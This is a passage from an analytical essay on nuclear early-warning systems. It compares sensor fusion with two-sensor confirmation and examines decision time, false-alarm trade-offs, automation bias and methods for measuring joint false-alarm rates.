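Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder among the uses of AI in nuclear command and control, but its reported uses involve aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. There is no public evidence that it confirms ballistic missile attacks. NORAD may have replaced it. In August 2024, Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* reported that US Northern Command, which has the same commander as NORAD, would move to another fusion system, Maven, that autumn. The commander's March 2026 report to the Senate, *Statement of General Gregory M. Guillot, United States Air Force* (Guillot, 2026), does not mention Pathfinder.

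Interest in fusion has continued. Forecast International's *NORAD's Two Paths Amid Modernization* (2026) describes an Air Force request for $39.2 million, partly for AI dashboards and alerts that merge sensor feeds with logistics and mission plans. The stated uses include border monitoring and detecting trafficking, but not nuclear warning. According to Peck, the threat-detection system that the Defense Innovation Unit solicited in September 2026 would send its results directly to other machines. If one of those machines ran a second classifier, that classifier's agreement with the first system would no longer be independent.

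### Fusion in Chinese research

China may rely on fusing data from different sensors into one verdict, whereas the United States relies on checking one type of sensor against another. Richter and Tom argue that such a check requires officers to know which sensor each piece of evidence came from, and that a fused verdict can hide this. They cite several studies by authors linked to the Chinese military that use fusion to judge whether an object is a ballistic missile. Researchers associated with a missile test complex in Xinjiang wrote one of these studies, aiming to make detection faster and more automatic.

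Richter and Tom also worry that, with missiles apparently on the way, operators might trust a fused verdict with a high confidence score instead of waiting for two separate assessments. Some Chinese analysts, however, expect AI to help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time.

Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and another Chinese group proposed combining several scans to reduce them. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. But most of the proposals that Richter and Tom found were technical, and few covered the procedures people should follow. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers were mainly concerned with missed attacks, unlike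 their American counterparts.

Richter and Tom name three signs that would suggest China does require two kinds of sensor to agree:

1. Fused results only advise or support a decision on nuclear use and do not form the basis for it.
2. Separate algorithms each assess the data from one type of sensor.
3. Chinese leaders discuss the risk of false alarms more often.

They found few of these signs. They write in their summary that China "likely lacks" American-style safeguards, a stronger claim than their conclusion that such safeguards are probably not a priority. They also acknowledge that a system that fuses data could still require confirmation from two sensors.

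The careful version is better supported, because technical papers show what engineers are studying, not what officers must do before they confirm an attack. The United States is investing heavily in data fusion while keeping its two-sensor practice, so research on fusion is weak evidence that a country has given up separate checks. The lack of public discussion is also weak evidence, because any country would have reason to keep its confirmation rules secret.

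### Designs in between

A warning system can use both methods if it keeps them apart. Saltini and colleagues describe roughly this arrangement in the American system. They write that an alert requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems, and that other software merges satellite, radar and intelligence data to support decisions. Their account may be too simple, since in 1980 a satellite detection alone could lead to a conference of duty officers. They acknowledge that they had to infer parts of it because much of the system is secret.

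A system can also collect separate verdicts first and fuse the data afterwards. Each classifier judges its own sensor's data, and the system stores both verdicts so that nobody can change them. Another program then merges the measurements to estimate how many missiles there are and where they are going. Officers get the more accurate tracks that fusion provides, and they can still see which sensor supported the warning. But if one classifier misses an attack, the later fusion doesn't change its verdict, so in the worked example this design still confirms only 67 per cent of attacks.

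Another design fuses sensor data for tracking from the start but not for confirmation. The merged picture guides missile defences and quick, reversible steps such as alerting bomber crews. Two isolated classifiers decide whether the warning may go further. Their inputs must branch off before the data are merged, which would be harder to arrange once FORGE handles both infrared and radar data. Staff operating the separate sensors must also not see the merged picture, or it will act as an intermediate alert.

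With the second design, officers will sometimes see an attack on the merged picture that the two classifiers do not confirm. In the worked example, this happens in about 16 per cent of real attacks, and officers would then be under great pressure to override the rule. But it also happens on 90 per cent of the days when a sensor sticks at 8. If there is one attack in a million days and one such fault in 10,000 days, faults cause more than 500 of these disagreements for every one that an attack causes.

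## The cost of waiting: time, missed attacks and human behaviour

When one system reports an attack and another does not, officers can wait for more evidence. If the attack is real, waiting leaves the President less time to decide. The value of an agreement rule therefore depends partly on how much delay it adds and partly on whether people follow it when they are frightened.

### Where the minutes go

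A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, drew up a timeline of the American response. An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust about a minute after launch. By minute four, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence in the threat. If it is medium or high, the President is notified between minutes four and nine. Ground radars do not detect the missiles until between minutes 10 and 15. The President has until about minute 17 to decide, and the launch order goes out between minutes 18 and 20.

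Submarine missiles can arrive much sooner. Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. The submarine columns below are rough calculations, not a published schedule. For radar, they use half the satellite warning time, because The Space Review reports that satellites could double the warning time for many submarine launches. The "latest decision" row is based on a 1975 RAND study described by the National Security Archive (2019). The study found that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President decided to launch them.

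| Minutes after launch | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine missile, 8-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the exhaust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| President learns of the threat | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| First radar detection | 10 to 15 | about 8 | about 4.5 |
| Latest decision for a launch before impact | 23 | 8 | 1 |
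| Impact | 30 | 15 | 8 |

For an intercontinental missile, the President would have both kinds of evidence for two to seven minutes before Global Zero's cut-off at minute 17. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, estimates that the President would have at most two or three minutes to weigh the options.

With the 15-minute flight, the radar confirms the attack just as the last chance to launch passes. With the eight-minute flight, a confirmation rule makes no difference, because that chance passes before the warning teams report. If the President needs two minutes to decide, a government could launch on satellite evidence alone against flights of 13 minutes or more, but could wait for radar only if the flight lasted at least 19. The rule therefore does the most harm when the flight lasts between 13 and 19 minutes. These figures assume that the first warheads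 hit the missiles the President wants to launch. If they hit Washington instead, the President may have to decide sooner.

Hardly any of the wait for radar comes from computing. Radars of the 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning of an intercontinental attack, and satellites could extend that to as much as 27. The 12-minute difference arises because a radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. In September 2026 the Pentagon solicited software that produces alerts within five seconds of receiving the data, so even an instant program would shorten the wait by only a few seconds.

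Two programs using the same infrared data could agree almost at once, but they would share the satellite's errors. A second satellite with a different view is a compromise, since it can confirm a launch while the motor is still burning and can rule out most reflections. A study of presidential decision time by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) recommends reducing the time pressure by adding new, more resilient sensors or making better use of data from existing ones.

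### Attacks that radar sees late or not at all

The Soviet orbital weapon of the 1960s is the clearest case in which radar confirmation comes too late. Radar might have detected the weapon only five minutes before impact, and its last rocket stage fired only three minutes before impact. If launching a response takes seven minutes, requiring radar confirmation would have prevented any response before impact.

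Satellites could detect that weapon at launch, but stealthy cruise missiles are harder to detect. Global Zero expects that Russian submarines off the American coast could fire cruise missiles that escape detection for their whole flight. Both classifiers would then return "no attack" because their data would show no attack, and no rule for combining their verdicts would correct the error. Hayes also doubts that a warning system focused on ballistic missiles can track cruise missiles, drones and other fast-changing weapons.

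### Speed first in the theatre, certainty first at home

Theatre warning, which serves commanders in the field, reports launches before confirming them. Under SI 534-16, the unit that detects a launch immediately opens a conference call and reports whether there is one missile or several, which country they came from and, where commanders require it, which areas are at risk. The Missile Warning Center then establishes whether the event is real, and if it is not, the unit sends a cancellation. Commanders accept the extra false reports because their troops may have only a few minutes to take cover and can come out again if the report is false.

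Strategic warning puts avoiding false alarms ahead of speed, because a President who launches missiles on a false report cannot call them back. Speed still matters, however. Hayes writes that the redacted performance measures include the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology and the time left before impact.

In a crisis, a site commander in the theatre system may drop the two-action release, which takes an operator perhaps a second. If a check that quick is optional under pressure, it will be hard to keep one that takes ten minutes.

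### Which error is worse

In the earlier example, each classifier had a daily false-alarm probability of 0.001 and detected 99 per cent of attacks. If an attack occurs on one day in a million, 100 million days contain about 100 attacks. Over that time, a government that acts on alarms from one classifier would act on about 100,000 false alarms and miss one attack. If it required alarms from two independent classifiers, it would act on about 100 false alarms and miss two attacks. The two-classifier rule prevents nearly 100,000 mistaken actions but misses one more attack, so it is better unless missing an attack is at least about 100,000 times worse than acting on a false alarm.

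At a base rate of one in a hundred, 100 attacks occur in only 10,000 days, and a single classifier raises about ten false alarms in that time. The rule still causes one extra missed attack but now prevents only about ten mistaken actions. It is no longer worth using if a missed attack is more than ten times as bad as a mistaken action.

In general, the break-even ratio is

(1 − *b*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*b* × *d*(1 − *d*)),

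where *b* is the base rate, *p* the false-alarm probability and *d* the detection probability. The formula leaves out lateness, which can matter more than the classifiers' own misses. Suppose that the second verdict comes too late in one attack out of five, for example because the missiles came from a nearby submarine. The pair then gives a usable warning in only 78 per cent of attacks instead of 98 per cent, and the break-even ratio falls about twentyfold.

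| Illustrative case | Break-even ratio, base rate one in a million | Break-even ratio, base rate one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts always in time | 100,000 | 10 |
| Second verdict too late in one attack out of five | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Each classifier raises ten times as many false alarms | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Common-mode failures have little effect on the ratio if the classifiers share 40 per cent of their false alarms and 40 per cent of their misses. The rule then prevents fewer mistaken actions but also misses fewer attacks, so the ratio stays near 100,000. If they share 40 per cent of their false alarms but none of their misses, the ratio falls to about 60,000.

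Whether a missed attack could be 100,000 times worse than a false alarm depends on the action the warning would trigger. If the action is starting bomber engines, a false alarm wastes fuel and may worry the other side, while a missed attack may destroy the bombers and kill their crews. A ratio of 100,000 is quite possible in that case, so a single verdict should be enough to start the engines.

Launching missiles on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. In a missed attack, the war has already begun, and launching does not stop the incoming warheads. The government loses the use of the weapons and command posts that the attack destroys. If enough forces survive to retaliate, that loss is hardly ten times worse than starting a nuclear war by mistake.

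An adversary could also exploit the rule. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways of feeding false data into a warning system: hiding real missiles, which a nuclear rival would be more likely to do, and inventing missiles to provoke a war, which a terrorist group or minor power would be more likely to do. Under a two-out-of-two rule, an intruder must deceive both classifiers to invent an attack, but only one to hide an attack. A rival that believed it could hide an attack might be more willing to launch one, which would raise the base rate of attacks.

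### Why the pressure peaks in a crisis

If the base rate of attack is one in a hundred per day, officials expect an attack within about three months. A lone alarm would then be genuine ten times out of eleven, and an adviser could reasonably urge the President not to wait for the radar. The two-confirmation rule is therefore easiest to defend when an attack seems unlikely and hardly anyone wants to break it.

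But the adviser's case depends on a number that nobody can measure and that frightened people may well overestimate. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides hold exercises and intruders have more reason to interfere with the sensors. If each classifier's false-alarm probability rises tenfold along with the base rate, the break-even ratio is 100 instead of 10.

A government could settle part of this beforehand. IDA advises deciding in advance what information the government would need after a nuclear strike, and how soon, because that would make the assessment more efficient and reliable. Officials could likewise agree in advance how long to wait for radar in each kind of attack, instead of arguing about it in the few minutes available.

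### Forces that can wait

The usual reply to the time pressure is that a government whose forces can survive a first strike does not need to act on warning, but the United States doubted that its missiles would survive. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the silos. According to Falcone and colleagues, the United States adopted the option to launch under attack in 1979 because it feared that a surprise attack would destroy its Minuteman missiles and command centres.

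Falcone and colleagues think this fear is out of date. They cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. They also cite an analysis that found the United States would have more warheads per remaining target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would already be empty. Submarines at sea are even harder to destroy.

Survivable missiles do not protect the people who give the orders. IDA considers an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. To deal with this, Falcone and colleagues support "decide under attack", a posture proposed by Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander. After a warning, the President could order a delayed strike. The order would stand even if the President died or lost communications, but the President could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false.

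A delayed order gains time, but the strike goes ahead unless somebody stops it, whereas under the proposed agreement rule nothing happens unless a second source confirms the attack. Falcone and colleagues admit that an adversary might fake an attack on several systems and then cut communications, though they expect other channels to keep working if no bombs have fallen. A safer version of the order would take effect only after sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, which would closely resemble the Soviet preliminary command.

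### When the verdicts differ

In any real attack by intercontinental missiles, the satellite reports the launch in the first minute, but the radar cannot confirm it for at least another nine. Until then, a false alarm caused by sunlight looks the same, because the satellite reports an attack and the radar detects nothing. The lack of a radar detection is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working and the missiles should already be in its view.

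When two classifiers read the same data, the chance that a split verdict comes from an attack depends almost entirely on the base rate of attacks. In the example, if an attack occurs on one day in a million, about 100,000 split verdicts come from false alarms for every one that comes from an attack. If an attack occurs on one day in a hundred, the ratio is ten to one. These ratios equal the break-even ratios because requiring agreement changes the outcome only when the classifiers disagree.

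According to public sources, people judge such cases in the United States. The head of Strategic Command explains the options during the emergency conference, but the President decides (Congressional Research Service, 2024). An unresolved disagreement could therefore reach the President, who has probably had the least practice of anyone at the conference in reading sensor data.

The default when the classifiers disagree matters as much as who decides. If the default is "do not launch" but officers may override it, overrides can easily remove most of the rule's protection against false alarms. The classifiers in the example pair disagree on one quiet day in 500 and both give a false alarm on one in a million. If officers overrode one disagreement in ten, they would act on about 200 times as many false alarms as under the strict rule. If they overrode one in a thousand, they would act on three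 times as many.

Theatre procedures, by contrast, do not let a missing answer delay a warning. When a participant in the conference call does not answer, the reporting unit says "Nothing Heard" and goes on to the next. This is sensible when troops need to take cover, but a launch rule that treated a missing second verdict the same way would require only one confirmation.

A sensible default might be to delay any launch until the second sensor has had a fair chance to detect the missiles, while officers take reversible steps such as alerting crews. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a malfunction. This could help explain why the sensors disagree, though officers would have to treat the result as evidence about a sensor, not as a third vote on whether an attack is under way.

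Sankaran proposes a program that would generate arguments that an alert is false when everyone fears an attack. He would train it on past false alerts and have it use more than the technical data. This might give a doubtful officer firmer grounds than the "funny feeling" Petrov recalled. However, the training set would be very small, and a program that called every alert false would almost always be right. Officers might also stop paying attention to it if they knew it was designed to argue one side.

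### Trusting the screen

People who work with automated systems tend to trust them too much and overlook problems the systems have not flagged, which psychologists call automation bias. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the Israeli magazine +972 that soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that identified Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), human-supervised American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003.

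Falcone and colleagues give two reasons why warning officers may be especially prone to this bias. First, an officer who reads a radar trace has to judge whether there is a missile, whereas a classifier may report only that an attack is in progress, without showing the underlying data. Second, the officer sees the classifier correctly return "no attack" day after day. This record is very weak evidence that the classifier can detect an attack, because if attacks happen on one day in a million, a program that could only return "no attack" would be right on the other 999,999.

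Two agreeing verdicts probably make the bias worse. In the earlier example, an officer who believes that the classifiers are independent would put the chance that a double alarm is genuine at 50 per cent. If the classifiers share 5 per cent of their failures, the chance is only 2 per cent, and nothing on the screen shows the difference. Sankaran quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the warning system reduces a leader's part to endorsing "the claim of the sensors and the communication systems".

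A split verdict may have the opposite effect, because the disagreement alerts officers to a possible problem with the first classifier. This advantage of showing officers both verdicts is an inference, and no published experiments seem to have tested it with warning crews. Officers might also learn to follow whichever classifier had been right more often on quiet days, usually the one that rarely raises an alarm.

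Accurate warnings do not guarantee good decisions either. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI can lead people into nuclear war without malfunctioning, because it delivers warnings and interpretations faster than they can absorb them. In their hypothetical example, AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving during a military exercise, and a worried official sees possible preparation for an attack. Two isolated classifiers would not help here, because both would correctly detect the launchers.

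Their evidence comes from survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. The participants read about an imaginary ground war against Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the fighting sooner and spare American troops. In one group, 31.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and in another, 27.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill two million. Slovic and Lin call this "psychic numbing", meaning that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent.

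*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), the source of these experiments, also reports that opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as projected American troop deaths rose. The participants were members of the public considering a first strike, with no missiles on the way, so the percentages do not apply to a President who has received a warning. The menu of options may still affect a President's choice in a similar way. If advisers present a large immediate strike beside a smaller one, the smaller one may look moderate, even though waiting for confirmation is also an option.

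### Sagan's problem with redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2004 that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. His article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, concerned the rush to post more guards at American nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan identified three mechanisms: extra components can introduce new common-mode errors, people can shirk because they expect others to do the work, and an organisation that feels safer can take greater risks, which he calls overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes these mechanisms and tests them in a computer simulation.

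In the simulation, common-mode errors made security fall again before it reached the desired level, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to common-mode errors. Ghaffarzadegan built Sagan's mechanisms into the model, so the results show what those mechanisms would lead to but can't test whether Sagan is right about them.

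#### New common-mode errors

Sagan uses the example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against a breakdown, but each additional engine could also catch fire and destroy the whole aircraft. Similarly, each additional guard could be an insider who helps the attackers.

Under a two-out-of-two rule, this argument applies mainly to missed attacks. Suppose one development team in a thousand contains a saboteur. With two teams, the chance that a saboteur could block a true warning doubles to about one in 500. Faking an agreement would require a saboteur in both teams, and the chance of that is one in a million.

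A second classifier requires extra parts, such as a component to compare the verdicts, and these can also cause false alarms. If that component wrongly signalled agreement on one day in 10,000, it would cause about twice as many false alarms as two classifiers with a beta factor of 5 per cent. A safety measure contributed to the false alarms of June 1980, when a faulty chip corrupted the zero-filled messages meant to check the lines.

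#### Shirking

A two-confirmation rule does not change how a program runs, but it may make the people who work on it less careful. A team might test its classifier less thoroughly because another classifier has to agree. Assuming a beta factor of 5 per cent, both classifiers would have to raise about 16 times as many false alarms as before to cancel the benefit of the rule completely, and carelessness seems unlikely to cause so large an increase.

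The officers' behaviour is a greater concern. Suppose that an officer working with one classifier checks the raw data and catches nine out of ten false alarms, so that one gets through every 10,000 days. If the officer stops checking because a second classifier has been installed, one gets through about every 20,000 days. The classifiers then raise 20 times fewer false alarms, but the number that get through only halves because the officer no longer catches any.

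Some of Sagan's critics think he exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Another, Apostolakis, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job. That objection does not exempt the classifiers from Sagan's warning, because each one returns a complete verdict.

#### Riskier behaviour

Overcompensation may be the most serious of the three for nuclear warning. Carroll, another commentator on Sagan's article, argued that the most important effect of redundancy is making people feel safe. A government that felt safer might give its officers less time to check an alarm, or keep more missiles ready to launch.

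The largest such change would be a decision to launch on warning. A government that intends to ride out an attack does not launch on a false alarm. If it adopted launch on warning because it trusted two classifiers with a beta factor of 5 per cent, the risk of a mistaken launch would rise even if the classifiers worked as designed, because they would produce a joint false alarm about once every 54 years by the earlier illustrative figures.

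## How the false-alarm rate could be measured

Joint false-alarm rates such as one in 54 years are illustrative, because no government has published a measured rate. The rate could be measured directly by running two classifiers side by side and counting how often both report an attack when there is none, but at the low rates that nuclear warning requires, this would take far longer than any warning system has existed.

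### Why a quiet record shows so little

Suppose that joint false alarms occur at a constant average rate of λ a year. The probability of having none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*T* is about 3. After *T* years without a joint false alarm, engineers can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any rate above about

3/*T*.

Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand years takes about 3,000 years without a joint false alarm, or about 4,700 years with one. The United States has had warning satellites since 1970. Even if no joint false alarm had occurred since then, that would only show that the rate was below about one in 19 years.

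Engineers often shorten such tests by running many copies at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that may fail on only one ten-hour mission in a billion. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Extra copies help even less in missile warning, because copies of a classifier that read the same data give the same result.

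Testing each program separately and multiplying the two failure rates would be much quicker, but it assumes that the programs fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they instead fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would still have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers might take this as proof of independence and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of a thousand. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence, but they cannot establish it for very reliable systems.

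If the example pair of classifiers went ten years without both raising a false alarm at once, that would be only weak evidence that their false alarms are independent. The chance of such a record is 99.6 per cent if they are independent, and still 83 per cent if the classifiers share 5 per cent of their false alarms.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit by a different route in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge of a program should believe after watching it run for a time *t*₀ without failure. The probability that it will run for a further time *t* is

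*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

For an observer with no other strong evidence, 50 years without a false alarm imply an even chance of another 50 and about a 5 per cent chance of another thousand. The observer can be more confident only by starting with strong evidence from another source, such as a proof that the code is correct. But a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description leaves out a certain kind of reflection, the program can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm.

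All these calculations assume a constant false-alarm rate. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms are more common early in a new warning system's operation. The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983, for example, came in the system's first year of service. A long record without false alarms on older software is therefore weak evidence about new software such as FORGE. Even repairing a program can invalidate its record, because the repair may introduce a new fault, and the only direct way to find out is to run the repaired program for a long time.

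Finding and repairing faults also becomes slower as a program improves, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure once 40 failures had occurred, and 70 times once 130 had. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

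### The count of 20,784 false indications

The best-known figure from a real warning system is much higher than any of these rates. The American system produced 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack from 1977 to 1984, about seven a day, and more than 5 per cent were serious enough to need a second look. *Let's go No-LOW*, an article on launch on warning, takes these figures from a 1986 issue of *The Defense Monitor*, published by the Center for Defense Information, but does not define a false indication.

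Other records suggest that a "false indication" was probably an event that led to a routine conference, and a "second look" was probably a missile display conference. The 78 display conferences of 1979 were equal to 5 per cent of that year's 1,544 routine ones. Barrett and colleagues' yearly totals of display conferences add up to 999 for 1977 to 1983, and 5 per cent of 20,784 is 1,039. Adding the conferences of 1984 would probably take the total past 1,039.

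If that is right, most of the 20,784 were not false alarms in the sense used here. According to Marsh, NORAD used Soviet missile tests to exercise its own system even when it already knew about them from intelligence, and it entered every launch it detected in the permanent record.

The yearly number of display conferences also rose, from 78 in 1979 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the rise to new, more sensitive sensors that needed calibration, more Soviet missile tests, and a change in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's criteria for calling a conference, so it does not show that the system was getting worse.

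The false-alarm rate depends on the definition. It could be seven a day if all indications count, 143 a year if only display conferences count, or slightly less than one a year if only threat assessment conferences count. None of these is the rate at which infrared and radar sensors give false alarms together. Barrett and colleagues assume that a threat assessment conference usually follows when a second kind of sensor confirms the first, but the four conferences of 1979 and 1980 do not fit this assumption well. One came from test data, one from a faulty chip and one from real Soviet missiles. The fourth followed a report from the radar at Mount Hebo, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls*. None of the four is known to have involved a satellite and a radar making separate errors about the same event.

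NORAD's false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s are not public. Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that NORAD had chosen not to release them. Podvig is fairly confident that the most serious Soviet incidents are known, but estimating the rate also requires counting the minor ones.

### Estimating the risk of accidental war

Some researchers have used the American counts to estimate how likely a false alarm is to start a nuclear war. Wallace and colleagues estimated that a severe false alarm that officers could not explain before the last moment for launching would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. Their estimate assumes that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a crisis, and it does not include the probability of a crisis.

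The result of such a calculation depends heavily on the deadline. Suppose that a crisis lasts 30 days and that display conferences occur at the 1983 rate, which gives 21 of them. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution, in which most alarms are brief but a few last much longer than average. Their most likely value for the average is 3.5 minutes. If officers have 12 minutes, the chance that at least one alarm remains unexplained at the deadline is then about 50 per cent. With six minutes it is 98 per cent, and with 18 minutes it is 12 per cent. (This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the model of Wallace and colleagues.)

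The exponential distribution matters as much as the deadline, because it determines how many alarms last much longer than average. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it mainly on mathematical rather than empirical grounds.

Their own model covers the whole chain from sensor to launch. They give each input a range instead of a single value, draw 10,000 random combinations and calculate the yearly probability of an inadvertent war for each. They assume that:

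- the American false-alarm rates of 1977 to 1983 still apply, and Russia's are similar;
- a crisis between the two countries begins with a probability of between 0 and 6 per cent a year, most likely 2 per cent, and lasts 13 to 30 days;
- false alarms occur at random and independently of each other;
- in a crisis, a single alarm that officers cannot explain in time may be enough to bring in the leaders.

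The preprint of June 2013 gives results for two cases. In one, leaders might launch on a false alarm even in calm periods, and in the other they would do so only in a crisis. (The preprint warns that the published version differs significantly.)

| When leaders might launch on a false alarm | Mean yearly probability of inadvertent war | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| In calm periods and crises | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
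| Only in crises | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The first range runs from one war in 14 years to one in 5,000 years, and the second from one in 20 years to one in 100,000 years. Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular values.

One reason the ranges are so wide is that there is almost no historical evidence on whether a leader would launch. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues found one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. If every launch probability from 0 to 1 is assumed equally likely at first, adding this case gives an average of one in three. For crises they found no case, so they used that assumption alone, which gives an average of one in two. These averages mostly reflect the lack of evidence and are not forecasts of what a president would do.

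Barrett and colleagues' model estimates how often a threat assessment conference would lead to the more serious missile attack conference from the number of times it has failed to do so. If none of *n* conferences has led to the next step, the average probability that the next one will is 1/(*n* + 2). For example, 32 such conferences in 37 years would give a probability of one in 34 and an expected interval of about 39 years between missile attack conferences. Sixteen in the same period would give a probability of one in 18 and an interval of about 42 years. Halving the number of alarms hardly changes the estimate, because it also removes half of the evidence that people handle alarms well. An agreement rule would have the same side effect, because if joint false alarms are very rare, there will be hardly any record of how officers react to one.

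Barrett and colleagues checked their result against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without an inadvertent war. By the rule above, this record excludes only average probabilities of more than 8 per cent a year. Their estimates are below that limit, as estimates a hundred times lower would be. They also note that their median is close to Hellman's rough figure of 1 per cent a year for nuclear war from all causes, but this is weak support because they took the probability of a crisis from Hellman. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysing sequences of events can help to find overlooked paths to nuclear war, but that applying the method in depth to deterrence needs much more research.

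### Measuring each classifier's own false alarms

Although a joint false-alarm rate is too low to observe directly, engineers can measure several of the quantities that determine it. The simplest is how often each classifier raises a false alarm alone, although ten years of operation would measure this only imprecisely. At the example rate of 0.001 a day, a classifier would raise three or four false alarms in that time. If it raised four, the 95 per cent range for its true rate would run from about one in nine years to one a year.

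Engineers can get an answer sooner by running a classifier on recorded data known to contain no attack and counting how often its score passes each possible threshold. In *GW-FALCON*, Papigkiotis, Vardakas and Stergioulas (2026) use the same counting method on simulated noise, for a classifier that looks for gravitational waves from merging stars. Their thresholds allow, for example, one false alarm a day. The noise follows a bell curve and represents detectors that do not yet exist, so the result does not cover the irregular disturbances of a real instrument. For missile warning, engineers would need recorded sensor data, and a ten-year record would contain few or no scores as extreme as those expected once in a thousand years.

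### Replaying harmless events

Engineers can also feed both classifiers the same recordings of harmless launches, sun glint and fires, and count how often both return "attack". Suppose that classifier A gets 20 of 500 recordings wrong and classifier B gets 25 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one recording. If both are wrong on ten, they have a common weakness that decades of ordinary operation might not have revealed.

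To turn these counts into a yearly rate, engineers must know how often each kind of event occurs. If kind *i* occurs *f*ᵢ times a year and *q*ᵢ is the share of those events that both classifiers misjudge, the joint false-alarm rate is the sum of *f*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ over all kinds. Suppose ten unusual research rockets fly each year, and the classifiers never both misjudge any of 300 recorded flights. By the same reasoning as for quiet years, *q* could still be as high as 1 per cent, so these rockets could cause a joint false alarm as often as once every ten years. Lowering that limit to once in a thousand years would take 30,000 recorded flights without a joint mistake.

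Testing is limited by the supply of recorded events, not by computing time. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their testing time of over a million years falls to about 16 months. Missile warning partly fits this description. At the Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month, 3,000 years would bring 234 million events, which a computer could replay at ten a second in about nine months. But nobody has 3,000 years of recordings, and replaying a short archive many times adds no new kinds of event.

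Simulated events could fill the gap, but they raise other doubts. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that fast, cheap computers now allow much more testing. The limit is then how far engineers can trust the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are right. In missile warning, that method may be an analyst's label or the simulator's record of what it produced. If the same analysts also labelled the training data, the test will count errors the classifier learned from them as correct answers.

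Hruby and Miller (2021) also point out in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems* that there are few data on failures of early warning systems, so developers would have to construct such data with care. A peacetime archive may also misrepresent a crisis. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how to use a program's failure rate in one environment to predict its rate in another.

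### Injecting faults

Replaying recorded data tests the classifiers, but many past false alarms came from the equipment around them. To test that equipment, engineers can introduce faults, such as a sensor that sticks at one value, a wrong clock setting, a corrupted message or a simulated attack left connected to the live input. They then record whether one classifier raises an alarm, whether both do, and whether the component that compares the verdicts wrongly reports that they agree.

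This is probably the best test of isolation. If a fault in classifier A's computer ever changes classifier B's verdict, the two are not separate, even if they were designed to be. One such result is enough to show this, so the test does not need thousands of years of data. It must run on equipment disconnected from the live system, because it could otherwise cause a repeat of the 1979 alarm.

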